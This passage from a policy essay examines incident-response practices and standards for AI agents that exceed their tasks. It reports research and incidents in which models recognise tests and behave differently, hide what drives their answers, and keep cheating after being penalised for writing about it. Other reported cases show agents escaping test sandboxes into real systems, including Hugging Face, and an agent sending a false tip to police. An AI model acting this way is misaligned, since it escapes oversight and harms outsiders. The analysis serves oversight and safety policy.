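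Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. The second International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts published in February 2026, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. A model may therefore behave well in testing but worse after release, and the developer has no simple way to find out beforehand.

A model can also mistake a real system for part of a test. OpenAI disclosed a test by an outside company, Irregular, in which the model was told it had no internet access. It did have access, and the made-up name of its target happened to match a real website. The model broke into the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

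The third failure is that the reasoning many models write out before they answer does not always reflect what produces the answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch a bad plan before the agent carries it out, which works only if the reasoning is accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues put hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and the figure may not hold for its successors.

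Training a model not to show signs of a fault can make the problem worse, because the signs may disappear while the fault remains. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. The researchers penalised the model for writing such thoughts. With enough of this training, it stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat.

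The second and third failures make the first harder to fix. A developer who thinks she has stopped an agent from leaving its task would normally check by testing the agent and reading its reasoning, but she can't fully trust either.

Some of the 2026 failures, though, were ordinary engineering mistakes. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one faulty test scenario, which it corrected. Under the classification used for the earlier cases, a test network's accidental connection to the internet is a flaw with a known fix, but the tendency of some agents to use such a connection has none. A single incident can involve both, and a company that has repaired the network may be tempted to report the whole incident as solved.

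### Ten practices for training and testing

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies based it partly on NIST's existing advice on handling cybersecurity incidents and on a NIST unit's experience of testing frontier models.

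CISA and five other agencies issued guidance on adopting AI agents in May, before the October practices appeared. The lawyer Frances Green therefore goes too far in her detailed National Law Review account when she calls the October practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. They are probably the most detailed official advice on keeping an agent inside a test.

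This table lists the practices in the order an incident unfolds. The last column applies them to Irregular's test, in which the target's name matched a real website.

| Stage | Main advice | Effect in that test |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents as little access as possible, and route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses | The gateway refuses to connect to the real website |
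| Detect | Define each agent's boundary, and watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network | An alarm goes off when traffic leaves the mock network |
| Respond | Stop the run automatically, pause similar agents and keep the evidence | The attack ends early, and the logs show what the agent did |
| Recover | Rebuild the environment, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Testers replay the same steps against the repaired network |
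| Report | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and meet any legal duty to inform the government | The website's owner finds out and receives a timeline |

A careful company would recognise most of this from ordinary computer security. The unusual part is that the agencies advise developers to build their controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers therefore have to plan for attacks by their own product, whereas TLS 1.3 warned about an attacker on the network.

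The agencies apply the same suspicion to monitoring. They say agents should not be able to access the logs or monitoring programs. Developers should attack their own monitors to see whether they fail, and assume that anything an agent writes may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family than the one under investigation. The agencies also suggest planting "canaries", items that an agent has no reason to touch, so that any contact with one shows that the agent has crossed its boundary.

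These layers are necessary because any one of them can fail. In the most serious incident of the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SC Media reports that they got out through a previously unknown vulnerability in a proxy, a program that fetched software packages for the test. The proxy was a controlled gateway, much like the one the agencies recommend. Nobody could have patched the vulnerability in advance, but an independent alarm on the network might have shortened the intrusion. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 agent actions from the incident.

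The agencies advise "training-safe recovery", which means responding to an incident during training in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. Baker and Huizinga's experiment shows the risk in the obvious response, which is to penalise the behaviour and continue training. The agencies have no method of training the behaviour out, so they ask developers at least not to hide it.

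Several practices leave the hardest judgement to the company. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should start or resume a training run, a test or a deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident, they should record the residual risk they have accepted, which is useful for establishing later who knew what. But, as with ETSI's security assessment, a cautious company and a reckless one could both follow the practice. The agencies also recommend independent external auditors, who might at least ask why the leadership was satisfied.

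All ten practices are compensating measures that reduce the damage when an agent exceeds its task. The reports they call for may also help researchers understand why this happens. Green expects the practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If she is right, a court may ask why a developer had no gateway. The court would find it harder to judge a developer that followed all ten practices and still lost control of an agent.

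### What the definition leaves out

The agencies use the term "control incident" for an event in which the AI system is the source of the harm rather than its target. In such an incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Green reports examples unrelated to hacking, such as moving machinery in unauthorised ways or making unauthorised payments. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

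An action counts as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying an instruction that a stranger planted in an email, or responding to a hidden trigger (a back door) that somebody deliberately built into the model. By this definition, it would not have been a control incident when Helen's email assistant sent her client's legal advice to the husband, even though her firm lost control of the assistant.

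Recording planted instructions separately from cases in which an agent exceeded its task without anyone's encouragement makes both sets of records more useful. Investigators should look for whoever planted an instruction and trace how it reached the agent, while an agent that exceeded its task without encouragement raises questions about its training.

People responding to an incident often won't know whether the agent followed an instruction in something it read or acted without one. Suppose an agent testing a hospital's booking software copies a list of patients to an outside server. One of the hundreds of web pages it read that morning may have contained an instruction to do so, or there may have been no instruction. The network log would look the same in both cases, and the developer may need days to read through everything the agent saw. It would be safer to respond to both as control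 incidents and determine the cause afterwards.

In Irregular's test, the operator had told the model to attack a target with a certain name, and the model attacked a website with that name. One company could reasonably say that the model followed its instructions. Another could say that it exceeded limits implicit in those instructions, and the definition does cover implicit policies. The agencies' examples of control incidents also include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, which favours the second reading. If companies classify such cases differently, a count of control incidents will partly reflect how they read the definition.

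The agencies ask companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. Those reports could become the best evidence about a failure that nobody can yet fix. Eurasia Review's article argues for a common format that records the assignment, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. This would let readers reclassify a case if they disagreed with the company's label.

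### Outsiders whose systems agents reach

The owner of the website in Irregular's test had no part in the exercise. The practices are for the organisations that run such tests, and the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, thinks this leaves out the victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. By his tally, the true number is probably over 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

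He accepts that the eighth practice tells developers to notify the people affected, but his best evidence is about how long that has taken. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach of three companies. Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days, so by the time victims hear of an intrusion, they may be unable to see what the agent did.

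Victims often can't discover these intrusions themselves, either. Two of the organisations Anthropic reached after its review had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A voluntary practice protects such victims only weakly. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours, but most victims of a stray agent have no contract with its developer.

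The critic's company, Mitiga, sells tools for detecting and investigating attacks on cloud services, and his advice is close to what it offers. He wants businesses to track each agent's credentials, learn its normal behaviour from cloud and identity logs, and keep those logs for longer. Much of this applies to companies that use agents themselves. Hugging Face would have gained nothing from an inventory of its own agents, because the ones that attacked it belonged to OpenAI. He has fewer suggestions for bystanders like Hugging Face. They should keep independent logs for long enough, be easy for developers to contact, and report the intrusion as they would any other.

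The criticism of the document's audience is still fair, and how the agencies consulted may help explain the gap. ExecutiveGov reports that feedback came from a task group in NIST's AI consortium. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the group brings together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations are well placed to explain how a sandbox fails, but they have less reason to press for a deadline for notifying third parties whose systems their agents have broken into.

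### Documents that publish the gaps

NIST has also published reports that describe a problem without telling companies how to solve it. One is NIST AI 800-4, issued in March 2026, which covers monitoring AI systems after release. NIST drew the findings from workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of the research literature, and organised them into current practices and open challenges.

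One advantage of AI 800-4 over a standard with a warning in it is that suppliers cannot claim that their products conform to it, because it lists unsolved problems and sets no requirements. Buyers can use the list to question suppliers, and research funders can use it to choose projects. The disadvantage is that nobody is required to act on it.

A later NIST report, on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, deals with incidents in the same way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes three of the problems the report raises. Ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that has access to other tools and services. A model may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened.

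Japan's AI Safety Institute also finds that established incident frameworks don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe. It works from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and proposes judging systems by how well people can see what the systems are doing and contain them. It also points out that a company that can't tell how far a failure has spread may have to shut down everything. Developers may find this more persuasive than a warning about safety.

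An international network of government bodies, whose ten members include the UK, Japan and the European Union, has also published agreed practices for evaluating AI, along with questions its members have not agreed on, in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Keeping the two separate is a good habit, but ETSI did not do this in its AI security standard.

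### When a safeguard can't be shown to work

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding than any of these reports. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to makers of the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The chapter covers risks such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

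A developer that signs the chapter must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept. It then tests the model, estimates the risk with the safeguards in place, and compares the result with that level. It must also leave a safety margin that accounts for how uncertain the tests are and how easily someone might get around the safeguards.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help plan an attack on a power grid, so it adds a filter that blocks such requests. The filter performs well in testing, but the testers suspect that the model detected that it was being tested, and they can't say how well the filter would work against a patient attacker. EN 304 223 would allow the developer to record this as residual risk, warn its customers and release the model. The code, however, counts the uncertainty against release. If the margin no longer covers that uncertainty, the developer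 has to add safeguards and reassess the risk, restrict who can use the model, or keep it off the market. If the model is already on sale, the developer may have to withdraw it.

Signatories must also take steps to reduce the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing below its ability. Their report to the Commission's AI Office must explain why they consider the risk acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its case depends on the model being unable to carry out an attack without expert help. If a later test shows that it can, the developer has to reconsider. The IETF's rules on known limitations have no such specific trigger for reopening a decision.

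The procedure's weak point is that each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk. A developer that sets it high enough can release almost anything and still comply. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but it has no agreed limit to enforce. Regulators in aviation or nuclear power can compare an estimated accident rate with an accepted limit, but nobody can estimate as reliably how likely an AI agent is to escape its developer's control.

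### Twelve company frameworks, scored

The developers' own frameworks show how they use this freedom. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and two colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risk management, examined twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They derived 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

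No company did well, with scores ranging from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the frameworks gave a numerical limit for acceptable risk, stated which capabilities would make the company pause development, or set out a systematic search for risks that nobody had thought of.

Stelling and colleagues graded published documents, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company controls 35% of the risk. The score would be too low for a company that takes precautions without documenting them, and too high for one that ignores its own framework. They also chose the criteria, and other experts might have given more weight to technical safeguards and less to governance. The scores date from 2025, so a company that has since rewritten its framework might score differently.

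The most useful finding is probably that a company's score would rise to 52% if it adopted the best existing practice from across the twelve frameworks. Going from 35% to 52% needs no scientific discovery, because some competitor has already written down the missing part, so a company can't blame the state of research for leaving it out.

Some of the remaining gaps are easier to close than others. The lack of a pause threshold is a missing feature, like the kettle standard's missing shut-off, because any board could decide this month which result would make it pause. A numerical limit on risk is harder because, although a board can easily write one down, its engineers may have no credible way to show that a model falls below it.

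### When the repair is a research question

NIST could have named a replacement for text-message codes and a date for the change. Nobody can name a fix and a date for an agent's tendency to exceed its task, but an author can still commit to research milestones, conditions for stopping, and limits on use.

NIST's plans after the May workshop come closest to a set of milestones. MeriTalk reports that NIST will update its main guide to incident response. NIST is considering one part on attacks against AI systems and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also plans to set up a community to share lessons and to examine how logging should change. Together, the two parts could cover both planted instructions and actions that nobody instructed, which would close the gap in the October definition. But these milestones are for documents, and NIST could complete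 all of them without making any agent more likely to stay within its task.

A milestone for the behaviour itself would need a test, but one failure can undermine the test for another. Suppose a standard promised to relax its rules once independent testers had run an agent 100,000 times without an unauthorised action. If the agent can recognise tests, a perfect result may only show that it recognised this one. An honest research plan would therefore need an earlier milestone, a reliable way to tell whether a model is treating a situation as a test, and it couldn't give a date for either.

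A developer can set conditions for stopping an AI system even if it can't fix the underlying weakness. Under the October practices, the developer should pause the affected agents and not restart them until it has verified the containment, for instance by replaying the incident against the new controls. A replay is a fair test of whether the developer has closed a particular route, but it doesn't test routes the agent hasn't tried yet. The condition also depends on the resolve of the people applying it, who may have a release planned for the following week. It would be firmer if the developer had published it beforehand and an outside auditor had to confirm that it had been met.

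Official advice already includes limits on use. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, released in May by CISA (2026) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is guidance for organisations that use agents. As quoted by TinyFish, an AI company, it advises them to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards "mature". This gives a rough condition for relaxing the limits, but an impatient manager could decide too early that it has been met.

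Suppose Priya runs the accounts department of a building firm and wants an agent to pay suppliers. A limit on use might let the agent prepare payments, but have the bank release money only to accounts that a person has added to a list. A stopping condition might require the firm to suspend the agent if it tries to add an account itself or uses a password that nobody gave it. The milestone would be independent evidence that the agent hardly ever does either, from tests it can't recognise as tests.

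The limit protects Priya's firm from the first day, whatever the agent writes in its reasoning or does in a test. The protection is incomplete because the agent could still pay the right supplier twice or ten times too much, so she would want a cap on amounts as well. The firm can relax the list if the research succeeds, and will have lost some convenience if it doesn't. Guidance for a failure with no known fix should therefore begin with the limits, use the milestones to decide when anyone may loosen them, and name who makes that decision. Under the October practices, the leadership of the company that wants to run the agent decides.

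## What the cases share, and the arguments for and against publishing

From TLS 1.3 to the October practices, authors made very different arrangements for the weaknesses they could not or did not repair:

| Weakness | Stated where | Limit on use | Repair known | Who owned the repair | Date or trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3: replay of early data | Beside the feature | Only requests that are safe to repeat | Only by giving up the speed | Application designers and operators | None | Same defences in the 2026 revision |
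| TLS 1.3: exposed server name | RFC 8744, in 2020 | None | Not ready in 2018 | TLS working group | None | Repair published in March 2026 |
| NIST: text-message codes | The standard, and a notice to users | "Restricted", with duties | Yes, stronger methods | Each organisation | NIST may change the status | Still restricted after 2025 |
| NIST: Dual_EC_DRBG | Nowhere | None | Yes | Nobody | None | Withdrawal after press reports in 2013 |
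| EN 18031: passwords, parental control, updates | The Official Journal | On legal benefit only | Yes for the first two | Nobody named | None | Unclear whether the text has changed |
| MCP: optional login checks | The specification | None | Yes | Maintainers | None for the next step | Several rounds of tightening |
| MCP: commands that start programs | The security policy | None | In part, through safer defaults | Application developers | None | Anthropic calls it expected |
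| MCP: planted text | The specification's front page | User consent, mostly as advice | No | Working groups | None | No change in July 2026 |
| EN 304 223: prompt injection | The introduction | Permissions must fit the function | No | Nobody | None | No repair so far |
| C2PA: stripped records | The EU's labelling code | None | For accidents only | Firms that signed the code | February 2027 for shared detection | 266 signatories by November 2026 |
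| Agents that exceed their task | The October 2026 practices | Least access, monitored gateways | No | Each developer | Restart after verified containment | Too recent to tell |

These cases are too few to prove anything about standards in general, but they suggest that having someone responsible for repairs matters more than setting a deadline. The exposed server name and MCP's missing login rules were both fixed without a deadline, because in each case a group stayed in place and kept revising the text. Two simple repairs for Dual_EC_DRBG were available from 2007, but nobody was responsible for making them. The only firm repair deadline, in the C2PA row, covers work that engineers already knew how to do.

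Whether people could switch off the weak part mattered more when no repair existed. A website can refuse early data and lose a fraction of a second. But a law firm can't stop its email assistant from reading strangers' emails, because it bought the assistant to do that. It can only switch off a related function, such as the assistant's ability to search old letters.

The cases also differ in who is harmed. A bank that enables early data will probably have to refund any customer it charges twice, so it has a reason to read the warning. Text-message codes put account holders at risk, but NIST at least required organisations to warn them. In the AI cases, the people harmed have often never used the product. The client whose letter leaked and the owner of the website that an agent mistook for part of a test did not choose the risk and were not warned about it.

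### Products that are already on sale

The law scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the most developed case for accepting imperfect standards. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, they call private standards the best "second-best" way to govern AI. They borrow from the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against the "nirvana" fallacy of rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Mueller and Yoo are comparing standards with government regulation, but the same reasoning applies to a committee deciding whether to wait. It should compare its flawed draft with what companies will do in the meantime without a standard.

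Governments seem unlikely to delay AI products until a standards committee is ready. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) finds that policymakers in the United States, the EU, the UK and Australia are shifting their focus from harm towards productivity and beneficial use, while still managing risk. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* describes a NIST project that aims to reduce barriers to using agents in healthcare, finance and education.

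Waiting also leaves other groups to set the rules. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts, including standards writers, users of standards and people at rival organisations. They report that industry consortia and government AI institutes already publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often work like standards. These bodies move faster than ISO, which takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, and work more closely with the leading developers. Interviewees said some of those developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal committees.

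Some of this private practice may now feed into a formal standard. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced in June that an accredited US committee, INCITS, had begun work on a framework for the risks unique to frontier AI. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, promised that the standard would ensure risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". That will be hard if the committee needs anything like ISO's 18 months, because AI capabilities shift significantly every few months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents.

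Roberts and Ziosi draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They think formal bodies should not try to "standardise the frontier", because such bodies are too slow and their members have to reach consensus. They think these bodies should instead write standards for well-understood problems and management practices, and partner with faster organisations that can work out the detailed tests.

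This division of labour makes sense for test methods, which go out of date quickly. It is less convincing for deciding how much risk a stranger should bear, since the faster organisations include groups of the companies that create the risk. Roberts and Ziosi accept that, without outside pressure, companies have weak incentives to write robust standards against harm to others. Their detailed evidence covers only bias in language models, where countries disagree about what is fair. A committee might agree more easily on security rules, since nobody disputes that an assistant should keep a client's letter private. The finding about speed applies to both subjects.

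### A safer product that more people use

An incomplete standard can still prevent much harm, because much of AI security is ordinary cybersecurity. CETaS's *Towards Secure AI*, a report from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, found that many of the problems are not new and can be resolved by updating existing cybersecurity standards. But if a standard makes people trust AI products, more people may use them, and total harm could rise even though each product is safer.

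Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies run an AI agent and 10% of them have an incident each year, which makes 100 incidents. A new standard cuts the rate to 7%. If the standard also encourages 300 more companies to use the agent, there will be 91 incidents a year. If it encourages 500 more, there will be 105. The total falls only if the number of companies using the agent grows by less than about 43% (10/7 minus 1).

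That calculation treats all incidents as equally bad. Suppose now that an ordinary incident costs £10,000, and that every deployment also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that the standard doesn't cover. Perhaps the agent wipes a company's records along with the backups, at a cost of £10 million. With 300 extra companies, the yearly figures look like this:

| | Before the standard | After the standard |
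|---|---|---|
| Companies using the agent | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Ordinary incidents | 100 | 91 |
| Cost of ordinary incidents | £1,000,000 | £910,000 |
| Expected cost of severe failures | £1,000,000 | £1,300,000 |
| Total expected cost | £2,000,000 | £2,210,000 |

Incidents fall by 9%, but the expected cost rises by more than 10%. The standard now reduces expected harm only if deployment grows by less than 18%. If the severe failure costs £100 million, the limit on growth drops below 3%.

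The companies' records would probably not show the problem. With 1,300 companies, the chance of a year without a severe failure is about 88%. In most years, anyone who counted incidents or added up losses would conclude that the standard had worked.

Supporters of publishing can fairly object that this example attributes all the growth to the standard. If the extra 300 companies would have bought the agent anyway, there would have been 130 incidents without the standard and 91 with it, and severe failures would be equally likely either way. The standard would then be clearly worth having. The example also leaves out any good the extra agents do.

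Much of the disagreement about publishing depends on how much deployment a standard causes. It probably causes little among software developers, who adopted MCP in huge numbers when it had hardly any security rules. Hospitals and banks are more likely to wait for assurance before they buy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more confident deployment, especially in high-stakes sectors, among the benefits of independent audits. A standard may therefore add the most deployment where a rare failure would do the most harm.

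### When buyers read conformance as safety

Mueller and Yoo concede that a premature standard can be widely adopted and still give "only the illusion of safety or security". This is probably the most serious objection to publishing a standard with unfixed weaknesses, since most buyers see a supplier's claim of conformance and never read the standard. Claims of conformance to EN 304 223 will soon become more common if the UK government succeeds in broadening adoption across industry, an aim reported in techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

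A product can also meet each requirement separately and still be unsafe as a whole. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns against standards that create "false confidence through isolated controls". Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but helps to cause harm once a developer builds it into software that chains many tool calls. The model and the software could both pass a standard that tested them separately.

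Without a standard, a buyer has only the supplier's word. A careful buyer can learn something from a conformance claim, as the law firm could about its email assistant, but the claim doesn't help a buyer who takes it to mean that the product is safe. A simple remedy would be to require suppliers to name the gap whenever they claim conformance, for example by adding that the standard does not ensure resistance to planted instructions. This would inform people deciding whether to buy the system, whereas ETSI's existing disclosure rule is for people who already use it.

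Measurable requirements would help as well. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that a standard for monitoring should specify how quickly a monitor has to detect a problem, how often it may raise a false alarm and how much of the system it has to cover. Products that conformed would then all meet the same minimum performance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that the evidence of compliance has to be good enough to reveal shoddy work and attempts to game the standard. It suggests that insurers could help design such standards, since they have a financial reason to get them right.

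### Early choices that are hard to undo

Opponents of early standards can point to the contest between two sets of internet protocols in the late 1980s and early 1990s. ISO planned its Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) architecture in advance, with the backing of many governments. According to Mueller and Yoo, the result was far more complex than was practical because its designers failed to account for what users wanted and what already worked. The winning protocols came from the IETF, which judged working implementations before it approved anything.

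NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) similarly warns that a standard developed ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

OSI is a good argument against standardising something that nobody has built. But a standard doesn't have to be complete, since the IETF has often published protocols with known weaknesses, including TLS 1.3. A committee writing a standard for AI should therefore leave out any safeguard that no one has tried. That would clearly allow a rule limiting an assistant's permissions, but would exclude a requirement that models withstand all adversarial attacks.

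The kind of standard also affects how hard an early choice is to reverse. MCP clients and servers have to follow compatible rules to exchange messages, so a bad decision in the protocol spreads to thousands of products and stays there. EN 304 223 mostly covers a company's own procedures, which one supplier can change without breaking anyone else's software, so a later edition can correct a mistake much more easily. People who write protocols therefore have more reason to delay a doubtful feature than people who write management standards.

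*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) responds to the objection that it is too early to set standards for mechanistic interpretability, a field even less settled than AI security. The field tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal calculations. The paper proposes starting with open discussion and drafts that people keep revising, and argues that even poor early attempts show where researchers disagree. If everyone waits, the field may grow too large and varied for anyone to organise. This is a sound case for drafting early, but a draft carries no certificate, so it doesn't settle when a company should be able to claim that it conforms.

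### An unsolved problem as a research agenda

If a committee admits what it can't solve, researchers and funders can see where work is needed. NIST's 2024 plan does this for whole subjects by sorting them into three groups:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready for standards | Security and privacy, testing methods, the origins of digital content, incident response |
| In need of more scientific work | Datasets for testing, ways to assess conformity with other standards |
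| In need of foundational work | Interpretability, arrangements that help people and AI make good decisions together |

Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan the following April with only minor editorial changes.

NIST's groups show that some AI standards depend on parts that are less ready than the rest. NIST considered security ready for standards but put conformity assessment in the next group, so companies might follow a security standard before there is a mature way to check that they have. Several of the AI texts also rely on a person to approve what an agent does, and NIST placed the design of such arrangements among the subjects that still need foundational work.

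It is uncertain how much research results from publicly admitting a weakness. Huitema's RFC 8744 described what a fix for the exposed server name had to achieve, and engineers built one. But prompt injection has been widely publicized and still has no reliable fix. The difference may be that the first problem had clear requirements for a fix and a committee that wanted it solved. A sentence in an introduction saying that a risk remains gives researchers much less to work with than clear requirements do.

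### Who signs for a known risk

Publishing a standard with a documented weakness passes that weakness on to other people, often people with little say in the matter. Someone like Maria, who manages rented flats and uses an MCP assistant, will never take part in writing standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that civil society, smaller companies and countries in the Global South were underrepresented in writing AI standards. One said that large technology companies pay some people generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

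*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) proposes a stricter way to handle known risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay in a series that presents the authors' own views. The essay compares the safety frameworks of five AI companies with practice in the petroleum industry, which often divides risks into "Unknown" and "Known". A risk is Unknown if the institution did not expect it, even if somebody there knew about it. It becomes Known once the company has documented it and either management has explicitly signed off on it or there is a plan to mitigate it. People who investigate accidents and near-misses try to turn Unknown risks into Known ones.

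By this definition, the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG was an Unknown risk when NIST published the generator, although a NIST cryptographer had asked where Q came from. IETF authors document the weakness if they follow the 2014 clause, but nobody has to sign off on it or plan a repair. NIST's rules for text-message codes require both a sign-off and a plan, which is more than the petroleum practice requires.

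Researchers at Oxford have proposed something similar for frontier AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. According to PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*, the proposal would automatically trigger a formal review, documentation and a mitigation plan when a model crosses a set threshold, perhaps by showing unexpected reasoning ability.

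A standards committee has no managers to sign off on a risk, as the petroleum scheme has, but it can require the companies that use its standard to sign, as NIST did. A plan can be honest even when nobody knows how to fix the weakness, because it can limit the damage without promising a cure. A more serious problem with the petroleum scheme is that a sign-off alone is enough, so a manager can accept a risk and do nothing further about it.

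The scheme also assumes that the person who signs has some right to accept the risk. Collman and colleagues ask how much residual risk OpenAI is willing to accept "on humanity's behalf". They believe advanced AI may well cause human extinction, but the same problem arises with smaller risks. The managers of a company that tests agents can accept a risk to their own servers, but not a risk to a stranger whose website an agent might attack. For risks to outsiders, a signature would mean more if a regulator or an independent auditor could refuse it.

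Collman and colleagues also want companies to state their uncertainty as a number, even if the number is a guess. They would accept an estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes that nobody has foreseen. Outsiders could argue with such an estimate, which they can't do with a statement that some risk remains, though the figure could easily look more scientific than it is. The frameworks in the essay date from December 2023 to March 2025, so its criticisms of particular companies may no longer apply.

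### What attackers learn

Publishing a weakness also shows attackers where to look. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep many details of their security confidential. They propose that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report, and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

Standards authors can separate the two kinds of information in a similar way. An attacker gains little from reading in a European standard that models may obey planted instructions, because security agencies and AI companies have been publishing that for years. The exact wording that gets past a particular supplier's filter would help him. A standard can state the general weakness and leave the working attack to a private report, at least until the supplier has had time to respond. Keeping the general weakness secret mostly hurts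 defenders, who then don't know they need a safeguard.

### Options between publishing and waiting

A committee can do several things other than publish a full standard or wait for a perfect one. Which of them it should choose depends largely on the kind of weakness:

| Option | Weakness it suits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower document status | A flaw whose repair is not ready | The document may gain full status before the repair arrives |
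| Narrower scope | A failure with no known fix | The hard part may end up with no rules at all |
| Withheld legal credit | A deliberate trade-off with a safer alternative | It works only where the law gives credit for following a standard |
| Fixed expiry date | A missing feature, or a repair on its way | Members can renew the text out of habit |
| Expiry when a condition fails | A failure with no known fix | Somebody has to watch for the change |
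| Graded assurance | Any kind, when buyers can't tell how thoroughly anyone checked | A high grade can look like a promise of safety |

A lower document status, such as ISO's Technical Specification, tells readers that the text is provisional. It suits a weakness that engineers expect to fix, because the committee can promote the document once they do. But promotion may not depend on a fix. ETSI's AI security requirements began as a Technical Specification and became a European Standard within about a year, through what the AI Standards Hub calls the European Norm Adoption Process. Prompt injection was no closer to being solved at the end of that process than at the start. A lower status would be more informative if the document stated which gap must be closed before promotion.

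Narrowing a standard's scope is the most honest choice when nobody knows a fix. In Roberts and Ziosi's subject, for example, researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applicants into groups, but they agree much less on what counts as fair in a model that writes free text. A committee could standardise the methods for sorting systems and openly leave out models that write free text. For prompt injection, a standard could cover assistants that read strangers' emails but can't send anything without approval, and make clear that no other assistant may claim to conform. The danger is that committees will use "out of scope" to avoid every difficult problem, so they should explain in the text what they leave out and why.

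Withholding legal credit makes sense for deliberate trade-offs where a safer alternative exists, such as EN 18031's password clause. If a feature is missing and the authors can write a clause for it, they don't need such a measure. If they are short of time, they can publish without the clause and give the document an early expiry date.

### Expiry dates

A fixed expiry date forces a committee to revise, renew or withdraw a standard. ISO already limits a Publicly Available Specification to six years, but that is a very long time for a text about AI agents. A shorter limit would put pressure on a committee that knew how to write the missing part, and buyers would know how long the gap could last. It would do little for a problem that depends on research. If the research wasn't finished in time, the committee would have to renew a text that was no better, or withdraw it and leave companies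 with no specification.

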